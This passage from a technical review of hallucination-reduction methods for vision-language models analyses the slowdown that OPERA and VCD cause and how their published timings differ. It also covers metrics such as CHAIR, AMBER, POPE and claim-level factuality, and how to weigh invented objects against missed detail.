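Evaluating the candidates takes more computation. The penalty includes the weights that each candidate puts on earlier tokens, which the model calculates only when it processes that candidate. Taken literally, the formula therefore requires the model to process 25 candidates for every token of the description. If all 25 run in one batch, a step takes about 24 milliseconds, 1.7 times as long as normal. Five passes, each covering one candidate per beam, take 80 milliseconds, 5.6 times as long as normal. Running the candidates one after another takes 25 times as long. The ninefold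 slowdown in *CRoPS*'s timings lies within this range. Huang and colleagues themselves caution that too many candidates take up a lot of time.

A rollback deletes tokens that the model has already generated. The trigger requires at least 15 consistent readings, including the summary token's, so each rollback deletes at least 14 tokens. Five rollbacks at one position delete at least 70 tokens, more than half the length of a 128-token description. The number of rollbacks depends on the picture, so the waiting time varies between descriptions.

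This account is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of OPERA as a "nearly free lunch". The phrase is fair in the sense Huang and colleagues intend, which is that OPERA needs no additional data, outside knowledge or training. But a reader who takes it to mean that generation needs little computation would be badly misled. The paper's experiments compare error rates and text quality but don't report running times or memory use.

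The benefit also varies widely between models. When Shikra described 500 photographs with a limit of 512 tokens, 55.8% of its captions contained at least one hallucinated object with greedy search, compared with 36.2% with OPERA. On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA reduced the share only from 45.0% to 44.6%, a difference of two captions. With a limit of 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5 improved more, from 20.6% to 14.2%. Huang and colleagues report only marginal gains for answers of fewer than ten tokens, because these end before stripes can form.

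Some of this computation may be unnecessary. Using two candidates per beam instead of five cuts the candidates per step from 25 to 10, and on LLaVA-1.5 it lowered the share to 41.2%, better than the default setting. On Shikra the smaller number gave a worse result than the default, at 43.0%. The rollback made little difference on LLaVA-1.5, where the penalty alone gave 45.2%, but on Shikra it lowered the share from 41.8% to 36.2%. A developer could therefore first try the method with fewer candidates and no rollback.

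### Calculating statistics inside the kernel

If a method needs only a few figures about attention, a modified kernel can calculate them without storing the map. Volodichev and colleagues built such kernels for programs that detect hallucinations. They sort the figures by the extra work each requires:

| Extra work | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost none, since the kernel keeps another running total | Share of attention on the prompt, largest weight, entropy (how spread out the attention is) |
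| Recalculating a few scores afterwards | A token's weight on itself, on the previous token or on the first token |
| A second pass over all scores | Total attention that a token receives from later tokens |
| Storing the whole map | Measures that treat attention as a network of connected tokens |

The kernel can compute the share of attention on the prompt from running totals. In the example with two blocks, suppose the first block contains the prompt and the second the generated text. The kernel keeps one total for all scores, which ends at 10, and another for the prompt alone, which ends at 6, so the prompt's share is 60%. The kernel cannot compute a column sum in the same pass, because the sum combines weights from many queries, and each query has its own total, which is complete only at the end of its row. The kernel has to finish all the rows first and then recalculate the scores.

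In tests of a single attention layer with inputs of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the running totals and recalculated scores together increased the layer's running time by 1% to 30%. With the second pass, the increase was 16% to 87%. The whole model slows down less because attention is only part of its computation. Collecting figures from every head and layer made a pass through Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000.

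The memory saving is clearer than the time saving. For a text of 7,200 tokens, including a 785-token answer, calculating the same figures from stored weights added 2.1 GiB and 501 milliseconds to the pass, while the new kernels added 23 MiB and 53 milliseconds. This sample had the most answer weights to store, so it shows the largest difference. For answers of up to about 100 tokens, both methods added about the same time. The comparison also somewhat favors stored weights, because that version kept only the rows for the answer and only one layer at a time.

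The new kernels were also more precise. Ordinary code rounds each weight to 16 bits before using it, while the kernels use 32-bit numbers throughout, and the error in the figures was roughly a thousand to ten thousand times smaller. The attention layer's output also differed slightly between the two versions. A test that runs the mitigated model with eager attention and the unmitigated one with a fused kernel therefore changes the rounding as well as the method, and this can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses.

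By this classification, OPERA would not need the whole map. Its window has a fixed number of positions for each new token, and these are known in advance, so it would be enough to recalculate their scores after the fused kernel finishes. A separate small calculation could then compute the column products and choose between heads. This would remove most of the overhead of reading attention but leave the beams, candidates and rollbacks unchanged.

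Volodichev and colleagues test their system only on finished answers. A separate model reads the answer and its source text in a single pass, and a simple classifier then judges whether the source supports the answer. The system can check text from a closed model this way, but it doesn't change how that model picks its words. Calculating the figures token by token would need a different kernel, which they consider possible but have not written. The existing kernels also don't support sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text.

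The low percentages for long inputs would not carry over to generation either. The current code adds about 60 milliseconds to every pass of Qwen3-8B, however short the input, mostly because the processor has to prepare thousands of small GPU operations and wait for results. On inputs of 90 to 253 tokens, a pass took 108 milliseconds instead of 33, although the GPU was busy for only 5 milliseconds longer. The delay is a small share of a single long pass, but if it occurred at every decode step, a step would take about 74 milliseconds instead of 14.4, and a 128-token description would take around five times as long. Volodichev and colleagues expect that compiled code and CUDA graphs could remove most of the delay.

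## Timing a method fairly

In published timings on LLaVA-1.5, generating text with OPERA takes about 2 to 16 times as long as normal. The timings used different tasks, answer lengths and code, so a multiplier from one paper is a poor guide to the delay users will notice.

### Five measures

Time to first token runs from the request to the first token of the answer. It consists mostly of image processing and prefill. Time per output token is the average time taken to generate each later token. Time per answer runs from the request to the last token.

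Throughput is the number of tokens or answers a machine completes per second across all requests. Peak memory is the most GPU memory in use at any moment.

A live service that displays or reads out text as the model writes it needs a short time to first token, and then enough speed to keep ahead of the reader. Time to first token is misleading for OPERA, because the software may still switch to another beam or delete text, so it can't safely show the opening words as soon as it has them. Time per answer is a better measure for OPERA and for any use that needs the complete text. For someone captioning a photo archive, throughput matters most, because it determines how many hours of GPU time the job takes.

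Peak memory determines whether a method fits on a GPU and also limits throughput. *Attention-aware Inference Optimizations for Large Vision-Language Models with Memory-efficient Decoding* (2026) reports that compressing LLaVA-1.5-7B's cache by about 80% made room for batches about four times as large, and that the total time for 100 questions fell by up to 54%. A method that needs a second cache leaves less memory for batching, which tends to reduce throughput.

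### Published timings on LLaVA-1.5

Most timings come from papers that propose a competing method, and their test setups differ. *ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) times LLaVA-1.5 describing photographs in at most 128 tokens on an RTX 6000 Ada GPU. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) gives the time per token on an RTX 3090, and *RVSD* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives it on an RTX A6000, with 32 tokens per answer. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the total time for outputs of 20, 50 and 80 tokens on an H800. *CAI* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) times the first token separately from the later ones, and *YARD* (2026) gives a total inference time.

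The table shows VCD and OPERA as multiples of the time without mitigation.

| Source | Measurement | Without mitigation | VCD | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Time per output token | 36.0 ms | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Total time, 20 tokens | 405 ms | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Total time, 80 tokens | 1,440 ms | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Wan and colleagues | Time per description | 3.47 s | 2.0 | 7.1 |
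| Wu and colleagues | Time per token | 29.65 ms | 1.9 | 15.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Time per token | 61.9 ms | 2.1 | – |
| *YARD* | Total time | 2.6 s | 2.0 | – |

VCD's running time stays close to twice the unmodified model's, as expected when two branches run in turn. In Xu and colleagues' test, the ratio falls as answers get longer because VCD's longer fixed delay at the start makes up less of the total time. Between 20 and 80 tokens, each extra token takes about 35 ms with VCD and about half that, 17 ms, with the unmodified model. Extrapolating to zero tokens gives a fixed delay of roughly 290 ms for VCD and 60 ms for the unmodified model.

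Li and colleagues' figure of 2.7 is harder to explain. In their test, VCD added about 60 ms to the first token and the same to every later one. A second branch with a working cache should add much less to a decode step than to a prefill. The equal additions would fit code that reprocesses the noisy branch's whole prompt at every step, although the paper does not describe the code in this detail.

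Wan and colleagues also timed HALC, at 22.6 seconds per description, or 6.5 times the normal time. HALC's developers had estimated 2.4 times. Woodpecker, which corrects a finished draft, took 3.1 times as long as normal. The methods ranked differently on memory use. VCD raised the peak from 14,945 to 15,749 MB, or 5%, while Woodpecker, OPERA and HALC each raised it by about half.

### Why the figures for OPERA differ so much

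The task used for timing matters because a yes-or-no answer of a few tokens is too short for a rollback. Li and colleagues list their timings beside accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects. If they also ran the timings on POPE, their figure of 1.9 includes no rollbacks.

OPERA slows down per token as answers get longer. In Xu and colleagues' test, each extra token took about 64 ms as answers grew from 20 to 50 tokens and about 81 ms from 50 to 80, while the unmodified model stayed at about 17 ms. More frequent rollbacks would produce this pattern, but so would the growing window of attention weights that OPERA has to process, and the two effects can't be separated using total times alone.

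The number of beams probably differed too, though it isn't reported for any of the four OPERA timings. In Wan and colleagues' test, OPERA used 7.8 GB more memory than normal decoding. Five beams with separate caches, plus stored attention maps for five copies of a 700-token prompt, would need roughly 7 GB, so their run seems to have used the default setting with full attention maps. Li and colleagues' run doesn't fit that setting, because OPERA's first token took only 1.1 times as long as normal, whereas a prefill of five copies should take several times as long. They may have used fewer beams or shared one prefill among them. Wu and colleagues write that every method followed its recommended settings and that every method used greedy decoding, but both can't be true of OPERA, which is built on beam search.

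The way the software evaluates OPERA's candidates could alone account for most of the range, since the earlier estimates run from 1.7 to 25 times the normal step. Beam search also involves work that a count of forward passes leaves out. *DRetHTR* (2026), a paper on handwriting recognition, explains that the software must rearrange the cache whenever it drops a beam, and that this memory traffic can take longer than the arithmetic. In a recommendation system, *Optimize the Cob, Then the Kernel* (2026) made beam search with 512 beams more than 25 times as fast as vLLM's standard version, partly by no longer managing the beams on the main processor between steps. Five beams involve much less of this work, but the result shows how much a timing can depend on the implementation.

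Wu and colleagues give OPERA's time per token as 464 ms with a standard deviation of 385 ms, compared with 56 ± 1 ms for VCD. Rollbacks probably explain why OPERA's time varies so much. The number of rollbacks depends on the settings as well as the image. *CLOSE* (2026) tested a different rollback method on 500 images with LLaVA-1.5-7B and counted 1,184 rollbacks with greedy decoding but only 101 with five beams.

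Wu and colleagues' copy of OPERA may also not have worked as its developers intended. In their captioning test, 70.4% of descriptions produced with OPERA contained a hallucinated object, compared with 57.6% without mitigation, and the rate of repeated phrases rose from 0.17% to 6.6%. Repetitive text might trigger more rollbacks, but Wu and colleagues do not state which task they timed, so it is only a guess that repetition affected the timing.

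*CRoPS*, whose timings appear earlier, reports that OPERA takes 9.1 times as long as plain sampling. Apart from Li and colleagues' result, OPERA took at least four times as long in every measurement on answers of 80 tokens or more, or of unstated length. Anyone who uses the available OPERA code for full descriptions can expect a slowdown of that size until a test on their own system shows otherwise.

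### How a comparison can mislead

Measuring time per answer favours methods that write shorter answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a steering method called VTI took 9% longer per token than plain sampling, but its captions were 29% shorter. Ignoring the prefill, a VTI caption would therefore take about 22% less time. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) measured a similar effect with a technique that repeats the image and the question in the prompt. The longer prompt takes more computation, but the average time per answer for the Gemma 3 models fell from 2.32 to 2.16 seconds. Seven of the nine models in the study wrote shorter answers with the technique.

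Yes-or-no tests mostly time the prefill, so they can understate how much a method slows longer answers. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, the first token, which includes the prefill, takes 73% of the time for a two-token answer with normal decoding. Even without rollbacks, OPERA would increase the time for that answer by 32% and for a 100-token answer by 91%.

A slow baseline makes overhead look small. Liu and colleagues' baseline took 61.9 ms per token, and VTI added 5.4 ms, or 9%. But an RTX A6000 can read the 14 GB of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model in about 18 ms. If the baseline took 18 ms per token and VTI still added 5.4 ms, the overhead would be 30%.

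Attention code can cause the same problem. If the baseline already uses code that stores attention maps, a method that reads them appears to need no extra time to obtain them. None of the timing tables for LLaVA-1.5 lists which attention code the baseline used. The methods from Wan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use attention weights while generating text, so their reported overheads of 7% and practically zero may leave out the time lost by giving up a fused kernel.

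Counting arithmetic operations does not avoid these problems. AvisC, another contrastive method in Liu and colleagues' comparison, needed 3% less arithmetic than VCD but took 32% longer per token. They attribute its slowness to running the model a second time and extracting attention weights.

Researchers also have to run their rivals' methods, and may not use the most efficient version. M3ID's second branch has no image, so it should need little memory and a short prefill. In Liu and colleagues' test, however, M3ID used exactly as much arithmetic as VCD and almost the same amount of memory, and took slightly longer to produce its first token. Wan and colleagues' timings show much the same pattern. Both teams probably tested code that keeps the full-length prompt in the second branch, which removes M3ID's main saving.

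The researchers' own methods fare much better, taking between 0.95 and 1.08 times as long as the baseline in the five papers by Wan, Wu, Liu, Xu, Li and their colleagues. Such low figures are plausible because these methods avoid a full second run. But the 0.95 is for Wu and colleagues' steering method, which performs every operation of the normal model plus some more. Its apparent gain of 1.6 ms is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 2.8 ms and is probably noise. Differences of a few percent between such methods therefore mean little without repeated measurements.

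### Newer models and busier servers

Fewer timings are available for newer models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from 2025, *Staying VIGILant* (2026) found that VCD took 1.78 times as long per generated token as ordinary decoding. The slowdown was slightly smaller than on LLaVA-1.5, but the second run still took more than three-quarters as long as the first.

*MHSA* (2026) timed a method that intervenes only when a detector suspects a hallucination. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took an average of 113.1 ms per answer without the method and 161.2 ms with it. The method corrected only 12.3% of the answers. If the others took no extra time, each corrected answer took about half a second, more than four times as long as normal, and hardly any answers took close to the 161 ms average. The paper also reports that throughput fell from 8.84 to 6.20 answers per second, but these figures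 are one second divided by the average time per answer, so they apply to a machine that handles one question at a time.

Such a machine is a poor model of a busy server. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, on 256 mathematics problems with one H100 GPU:

| Software and batching | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, one request at a time | 24.1 |
| Hugging Face, batches of 32 | 653.5 |
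| vLLM, which forms its own batches | 13,392.5 |

A method that runs only in the Hugging Face library could have no overhead of its own and still cut throughput by a factor of 20 compared with vLLM. For a company with many users, this loss would matter far more than the difference between VCD and a method that needs only one run.

Model size affects speed less than one might expect when a GPU serves one request. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) measured 61 tokens per second for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 47 for the 8-billion version. Reading four times as many parameters added only about 5 ms to each step, so much of the time must go to work that does not grow with the model, such as launching GPU programs. An overhead measured on one model may therefore not apply to another, even in the same family.

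None of the VCD or OPERA timings above is reported for a batch of more than one request. They therefore cannot confirm what the earlier calculations suggest, that VCD with its two branches batched adds little time for a single user but more on a full server.

### A measuring procedure

*When Do Fewer Visual Tokens Accelerate Multimodal Inference?* (2026) shows how to time single requests carefully. It used 120 examples, drawn equally from three datasets and four ranges of image-token count. Each method had 20 warm-up runs, then five runs per example in random order. The timing covered everything except loading image files, including image preprocessing and every decision the method made while running. Every method ran on the same examples, so the analysis could use paired comparisons and calculate confidence intervals.

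A test of a hallucination method can follow the same design, with some additions:

1. Use the model, GPU, image sizes and requests of the intended application. Keep numerical precision and decoding settings the same for every method.
2. Time the unmodified model with its fastest attention code, then with the code that the method requires. The difference is the cost of attention access. For a method that uses beams, also time ordinary beam search with the same number of beams.
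3. Discard the warm-up runs, randomise the order of the rest and wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. Include detectors, extra images and any other outside model.
4. Force outputs of several fixed lengths, such as 20, 80 and 300 tokens, to measure speed. Then let the model stop by itself, and record the length of each answer along with its time.
5. Report time to first token, time per output token, time per answer and peak memory. Give the median and the 95th percentile as well as the mean, and count rollbacks or corrections where the method makes them.
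6. Send more and more requests at once until memory runs out or answers become too slow. Compare the highest throughput with and without the method, using the best serving software that each can run on.

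## Scoring hallucination and detail together

Error rates mean little without a measure of how much true content the answers contain, because a model that answered every request with "This is a photograph" would never invent an object. Several widely used benchmarks lack such a measure, and each can detect only some kinds of error.

### Counting objects

CHAIR, the standard measure of invented objects in captions, comes from the 2018 study by Rohrbach and colleagues. It compares the objects that a caption names with those in the photograph, and it has two versions:

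CHAIR-S = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

CHAIR-I = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

The photographs come from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlines and labels for objects in 80 categories. The software converts the caption's words to the singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it has an outline or if someone who captioned the photograph for COCO mentioned it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone causes some objects in the photograph to be counted as hallucinated. COCO outlines dining tables but not coffee tables, for instance, and human captions often leave objects out.

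Neither version of CHAIR registers a real object that the caption fails to mention. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, ran into this problem because they train a model by rewarding it for good captions. If the reward depended only on CHAIR-I, the model could earn it by naming fewer objects. They therefore use three further quantities:

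precision = correctly named objects ÷ all named objects = 1 − CHAIR-I

object recall = correctly named objects ÷ all objects in the image

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low.

Suppose a photograph has eight annotated objects. Caption A names seven of them and two objects that are not there. Caption B names five of the eight and nothing else.

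| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named | 9 | 5 |
| CHAIR-I | 2 ÷ 9 = 22% | 0% |
| Precision | 78% | 100% |
| Object recall | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Caption B has the better CHAIR-I and caption A has the better F1. CHAIR-S counts A as a failed caption, and would count it the same way whether it had one invented object or ten.

The same reversal occurs in real results. Nguyen and colleagues began InstructBLIP's prompt with instructions designed to prevent hallucination, and CHAIR-S fell from 59.1% to 45.1% and CHAIR-I from 25.8% to 20.9%. Object recall, labelled coverage in their results, fell from 71.3% to 63.1%. F1 calculated from these averages fell from about 0.73 to 0.70. LURE, a method in the same comparison that revises finished captions, has the lowest CHAIR-I, 5.1%, but the table gives no coverage for it, so readers can't tell how much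 of the reduction came from describing less. Reporting is better in some recent papers. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, for example, a 2026 paper on attention heads, prints F1 next to CHAIR and marks some CHAIR scores as potentially unreliable.

### What CHAIR misses and what it wrongly flags

CHAIR does not score attributes, counts or relations. If a caption describes a medicine bottle but gives the wrong dose, CHAIR counts the bottle as a correct object and ignores the dose. It also ignores objects outside its 80 categories, so mentioning a lamp does not affect the score, whether or not the lamp is in the image.

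The opposite mistake, reporting a hallucination where there is none, is also common. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO photographs and inspected the hallucinations that CHAIR reported. More than 55% were false alarms. Some came from the rules for finding objects. The software counted "orange juice" as an orange and "toilet bowl" as a bowl. It also reported a passenger when the caption described seats for passengers, and a car when the caption said there were no cars. Others came from incomplete annotations, which often leave out a laptop's keyboard, a distant traffic light or the table under the main subject.

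Such omissions can distort a comparison. If one of caption A's two supposedly absent objects is in the photograph, the image has nine objects and A names eight of them. A's CHAIR-I is then 11% and its F1 0.89, while B's F1 drops to 0.71. Feng and colleagues argue that more detailed captions produce more of both kinds of false alarm, which would put a method that preserves detail at a disadvantage. But they checked only the hallucinations that CHAIR reported, so their figure does not show how many real hallucinations CHAIR misses.

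CHAIR scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that CHAIR-S for the original LLaVA rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when the prompt asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", partly because the descriptions were longer. Scores from papers that use different prompts are therefore not comparable.

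### AMBER

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a benchmark with fuller annotations. They collected 1,004 images and listed the visible objects in each, including background objects such as carpets and floors. They also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to imagine. The benchmark asks the model to describe the image and calculates four scores for each description:

- CHAIR is the share of named objects that are not in the image.
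- Cover is the share of annotated objects that the description names, which is the same as object recall.
- Hal is 1 if the description contains any hallucinated object and 0 otherwise.
- Cog is the share of named objects that appear on the list of likely inventions.

AMBER calculates each score per image, then averages over all images. CHAIR-I on COCO instead pools the mentions from all captions, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. Suppose one caption names two objects and another names ten, and one of the objects in each caption is absent from the image. AMBER's average is 30%, while the pooled figure is 2 out of 12, or 17%. A CHAIR of 8% on AMBER and a CHAIR-I of 8% on COCO would therefore not be equivalent even if the images were the same.

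Like CHAIR-S, Hal can penalise a model for giving more detail. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 4.6% of the objects GPT-4V named were hallucinated, compared with 5.5% for Qwen-VL. GPT-4V still had the worse Hal, at 30.7% against 23.6%. Its Cover was much higher, at 67.1% against 49.4%, so each description had more opportunities for an error.

The benchmark also includes yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and direct contact between objects. The overall AMBER Score combines the two parts:

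AMBER Score = (1 − CHAIR + F1) ÷ 2

The F1 in this formula comes from the yes-or-no questions, and the formula does not include Cover, so the score can rise when descriptions lose detail. *SAVAA*, a 2026 paper, reports that its method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's AMBER Score from 92.04 to 92.50 while Cover fell from 73.59% to 72.12%. F1 stayed at 91.74, so the whole gain came from the lower CHAIR. The loss of Cover is small, but someone who saw only the AMBER Score would miss it.

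### Yes-or-no questions

POPE, the benchmark that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the difficulty of finding objects in free text. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects come from three selections:

- Random objects that are not in the image.
- Popular objects, which are the most frequent ones in the dataset.
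- Adversarial objects, which often appear together with those in the image, as forks do with plates.

A commonly used version of POPE has 27,000 questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes it as 500 images from each of three datasets, with six questions per image for each selection. POPE is scored on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with "yes" as the positive answer. A model that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, so 0.67 is a baseline for judging F1 scores.

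*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a broader test of vision-language models. Researchers who study hallucination usually use four of its subtasks, which cover the existence, number, position and colour of objects. Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct, for a maximum of 200. Each of these subtasks has only 30 images, so a single wrong answer reduces a perfect score to 195, and a five-point gain on one subtask may not reflect a real improvement.

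Neither test can detect lost detail, because the question already names the object. A model may confirm that there is a spoon on the table but leave it out of its description. POPE's recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms when asked, which differs from object recall in a caption. AMBER's question part counts "no" as the positive answer, so its recall is the share of absent objects and false details that the model rejects.

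A drop in recall on POPE can still be a warning sign. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that most of the methods it compared gained precision on POPE but lost recall, so the model more often answered that an object was absent when it was present.

Yes-or-no tests can also understate hallucination in descriptions. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 500 descriptions and then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. It answered "no" in about 10% of cases, and in those cases a combination of three object detectors tended to agree with the "no". The model had therefore described some objects that it could correctly reject when asked directly.

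### Scoring the description as a whole

*CLAIR* (Chan, Petryk and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to score captions. The model is given the caption and one or more reference captions written by people, but not the image. It rates from 0 to 100 how likely the captions are to describe the same image, and gives a reason. On one set of short captions, CLAIR's correlation with human ratings was 0.62 using GPT-3.5, compared with 0.45 for SPICE, an older measure that matches objects and relations. The correlation between human raters was 0.74.

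A CLAIR score combines errors and omissions in unknown proportions. In one example from the CLAIR paper, the caption describes a boy jumping into a pool, while the references describe a lake. The judge's explanation is mostly about missing details, such as the pier and the boy holding his nose. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that CLAIR has no fixed scoring rules, so a change in the score can't be traced to a particular change in the caption. They also warn that companies can alter or withdraw the closed models used as judges, which makes old and new scores hard to compare.

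Feng and colleagues use CLIP instead, which represents pictures and text as lists of numbers called embeddings. Their method divides the image into annotated regions and the caption into sentences, and adds the whole image and the whole caption. For each region, it takes the k sentences with the most similar embeddings and finds the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the region's embedding:

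score of a region = length of the closest weighted sum ÷ length of the region's embedding

With k = 1, this score is the cosine similarity between a region and its best-matching sentence. CLIP-Recall is the average of the score over all regions. CLIP-Precision conversely measures how well the regions can reproduce each sentence. CLIP-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

These measures don't need a list of object categories, but they do need images with annotated regions. Their values are also hard to interpret. A CLIP-Recall of 25 does not mean that the caption covers a quarter of the image. For LLaVA-1.5 with k = 3, the five decoding methods that Feng and colleagues compare all score between 25.4 and 25.8. Changing k to 10 raises the score for greedy search by 0.9, more than twice the largest difference between methods. Only scores with the same k are comparable, and even then a difference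 of 0.1 is weak evidence of a difference that readers of the captions would notice.

### Checking individual claims

Measures for whole descriptions can also overlook plain errors. In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) planted errors in detailed captions written by people. One caption describes a cat on a wooden floor trying to catch a feather flying above it. The researchers added a red ball that wasn't there, changed the wooden floor to metal, or moved the feather below the cat. They scored all the versions with several measures, including CLIPScore, which compares the embeddings of the whole image and the whole caption, and ALOHa, which uses a language model to compare the caption's objects with those in a reference. The last column shows their own measure, factuality.

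| Caption | CLIPScore | ALOHa | CLAIR | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.3 | 36.2 | 86.9 | 62.8 |
| Invented object added | 81.0 | 31.5 | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attributes changed | 80.9 | 34.3 | 80.0 | 60.9 |
| Relations changed | 81.4 | 36.9 | 83.5 | 51.9 |

CLIPScore hardly changed, and CLIPScore and ALOHa rated the captions with false relations slightly above the originals. Lee and colleagues explain that CLIP processes at most 77 tokens and is largely insensitive to word order. Feng and colleagues' measures avoid most of the length problem by using single sentences, but they probably also handle relations poorly. CLAIR detected every type of error, though an invented object lowered its score by only 1.7 points.

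To calculate factuality, GPT-4o splits the caption into claims that can be true or false. "A house has a red roof and a chimney" becomes one claim about the roof and one about the chimney. GPT-4o then checks each claim against the image and a reference caption:

factuality = true claims ÷ (true claims + false claims)

Lee and colleagues measure detail by coverage, the share of questions about an image that a language model answers correctly from the caption alone. They wrote 19,899 multiple-choice questions about 400 images with the help of GPT-4o, and people corrected the questions and supplied the answers. The questions range from the main subject of a photograph to the type of ornament on a table.

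Idefics2-8B, a model from 2024, shows why both numbers are necessary. Its factuality of 85.2% was the highest of the eight models tested, above GPT-4V's 78.6%, but it wrote short, safe descriptions, and its coverage was only 13.4%, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4V. POPE scores did not reflect this, since the model's F1 of 86.2 was almost the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B's 86.1. Lee and colleagues also report the mean of CLAIR, factuality and coverage, but this hides the problem too. It ranks Idefics2-8B above LLaVA-1.5-7B, although Idefics2-8B's captions answered fewer than half as many questions.

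Factuality agreed with human preferences better than two earlier measures of the same type, with a rank correlation of 0.70 against 0.63 and 0.68. But the original captions in the test above, carefully written by people, scored only 62.8%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's limited understanding of images. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing captions of the same images, scored by the same judge, than for estimating what share of the claims are false.

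Newer benchmarks for detailed captions mostly keep this separation between false claims and missing facts:

- *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) calculates precision from single claims and recall from questions that a model answers without seeing the image. In one of its examples, three captions answer the same 20 of 23 questions but differ widely in length and precision.
- *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts false claims and missing facts on 160 images with captions by people. Its purpose is to distinguish a model that sees better from one that has only become more cautious.
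- *CAPEval* (2026) has 300 images with full human captions, which its developers split into checklists of single statements in eight categories.
- CompreCap has 560 images and scores the coverage of objects along with the accuracy of their attributes and relations, according to *CycleCap* (2026).

Most of these benchmarks are small, and many use a language model as the judge. Such judges tend to favour longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews the evidence, most of which concerns text. The report is by DatologyAI, a data company that sells a way of making models more concise. On one benchmark for text chatbots, correcting the judge's scores for length raised their agreement with a ranking by human voters from 0.94 to 0.98. The bias matters for any single score that rewards detail. Checking one claim at a time leaves less room for it, because the judge doesn't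 grade the whole answer.

### How much an invented object should count

F1 treats an invented object and a missed one as equally bad. This is easier to see in another form of the formula:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + invented + missed)

Caption A in the earlier example has two invented objects and one missed object, and caption B has three missed objects. Each has three errors, so A scores higher only because it names more objects correctly.

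Because F1 weights precision and recall equally, a model can raise its expected score by adding an object that is more likely to be absent than present. Adding an object to a caption raises F1 on average if the probability that the object is in the picture is more than half the current F1. For caption B, which has an F1 of 0.77, that threshold is about 38%. Guessing this way may be acceptable for searching a photo archive, where a person can reject a wrong result at a glance, but it is a bad rule for captions meant for someone who cannot see the picture.

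A more general version of the score allows other weights:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is F1. With β = 0.5, a missed object counts a quarter as much as an invented one, and caption B scores higher, at 0.89 against 0.80. The two captions tie when an invented object counts 1.6 times as much as a missed one, so even a moderate preference for correctness reverses the F1 ranking.

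Research on human preferences supports giving more weight to correctness, but it doesn't establish how much more. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a competition for describing film clips in which correctness mattered more to the human judges than specificity. Visually impaired people were divided in the 2017 study mentioned earlier, but Rohrbach and colleagues note that hallucination is an obvious concern for the many who value correctness over coverage. Captions at that time were usually a single sentence, so these preferences may not apply to long descriptions, in which leaving out one object matters less and a false one is harder to notice.

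Rohrbach and colleagues asked people to rate captions of 500 photographs from 1 to 5. Adding CHAIR-I to CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, raised the correlation with these ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. Hallucination therefore affected the ratings but explained only a small part of them. Raters also disagreed with one another on the caption sets that Chan and colleagues used for another test, where the correlation between their scores was 0.27 for correctness and 0.23 for coverage.

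Blind users' satisfaction ratings would not settle the question, because users can't count errors they never discover. The participants in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, for example, trusted their application despite its frequent wrong answers. The harm from an error also depends on the object. F1 counts a missed spoon and a missed car equally, but the car matters far more at a street crossing.

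Some evaluations let the judge decide how to weight hallucination against omission. One prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* tells the judge to penalise hallucination more than omission, without specifying how much more. Publishing the number of correct, invented and missed objects would be more useful, since anyone choosing a method could then apply weights that suit their own users.

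## How suppression removes true detail

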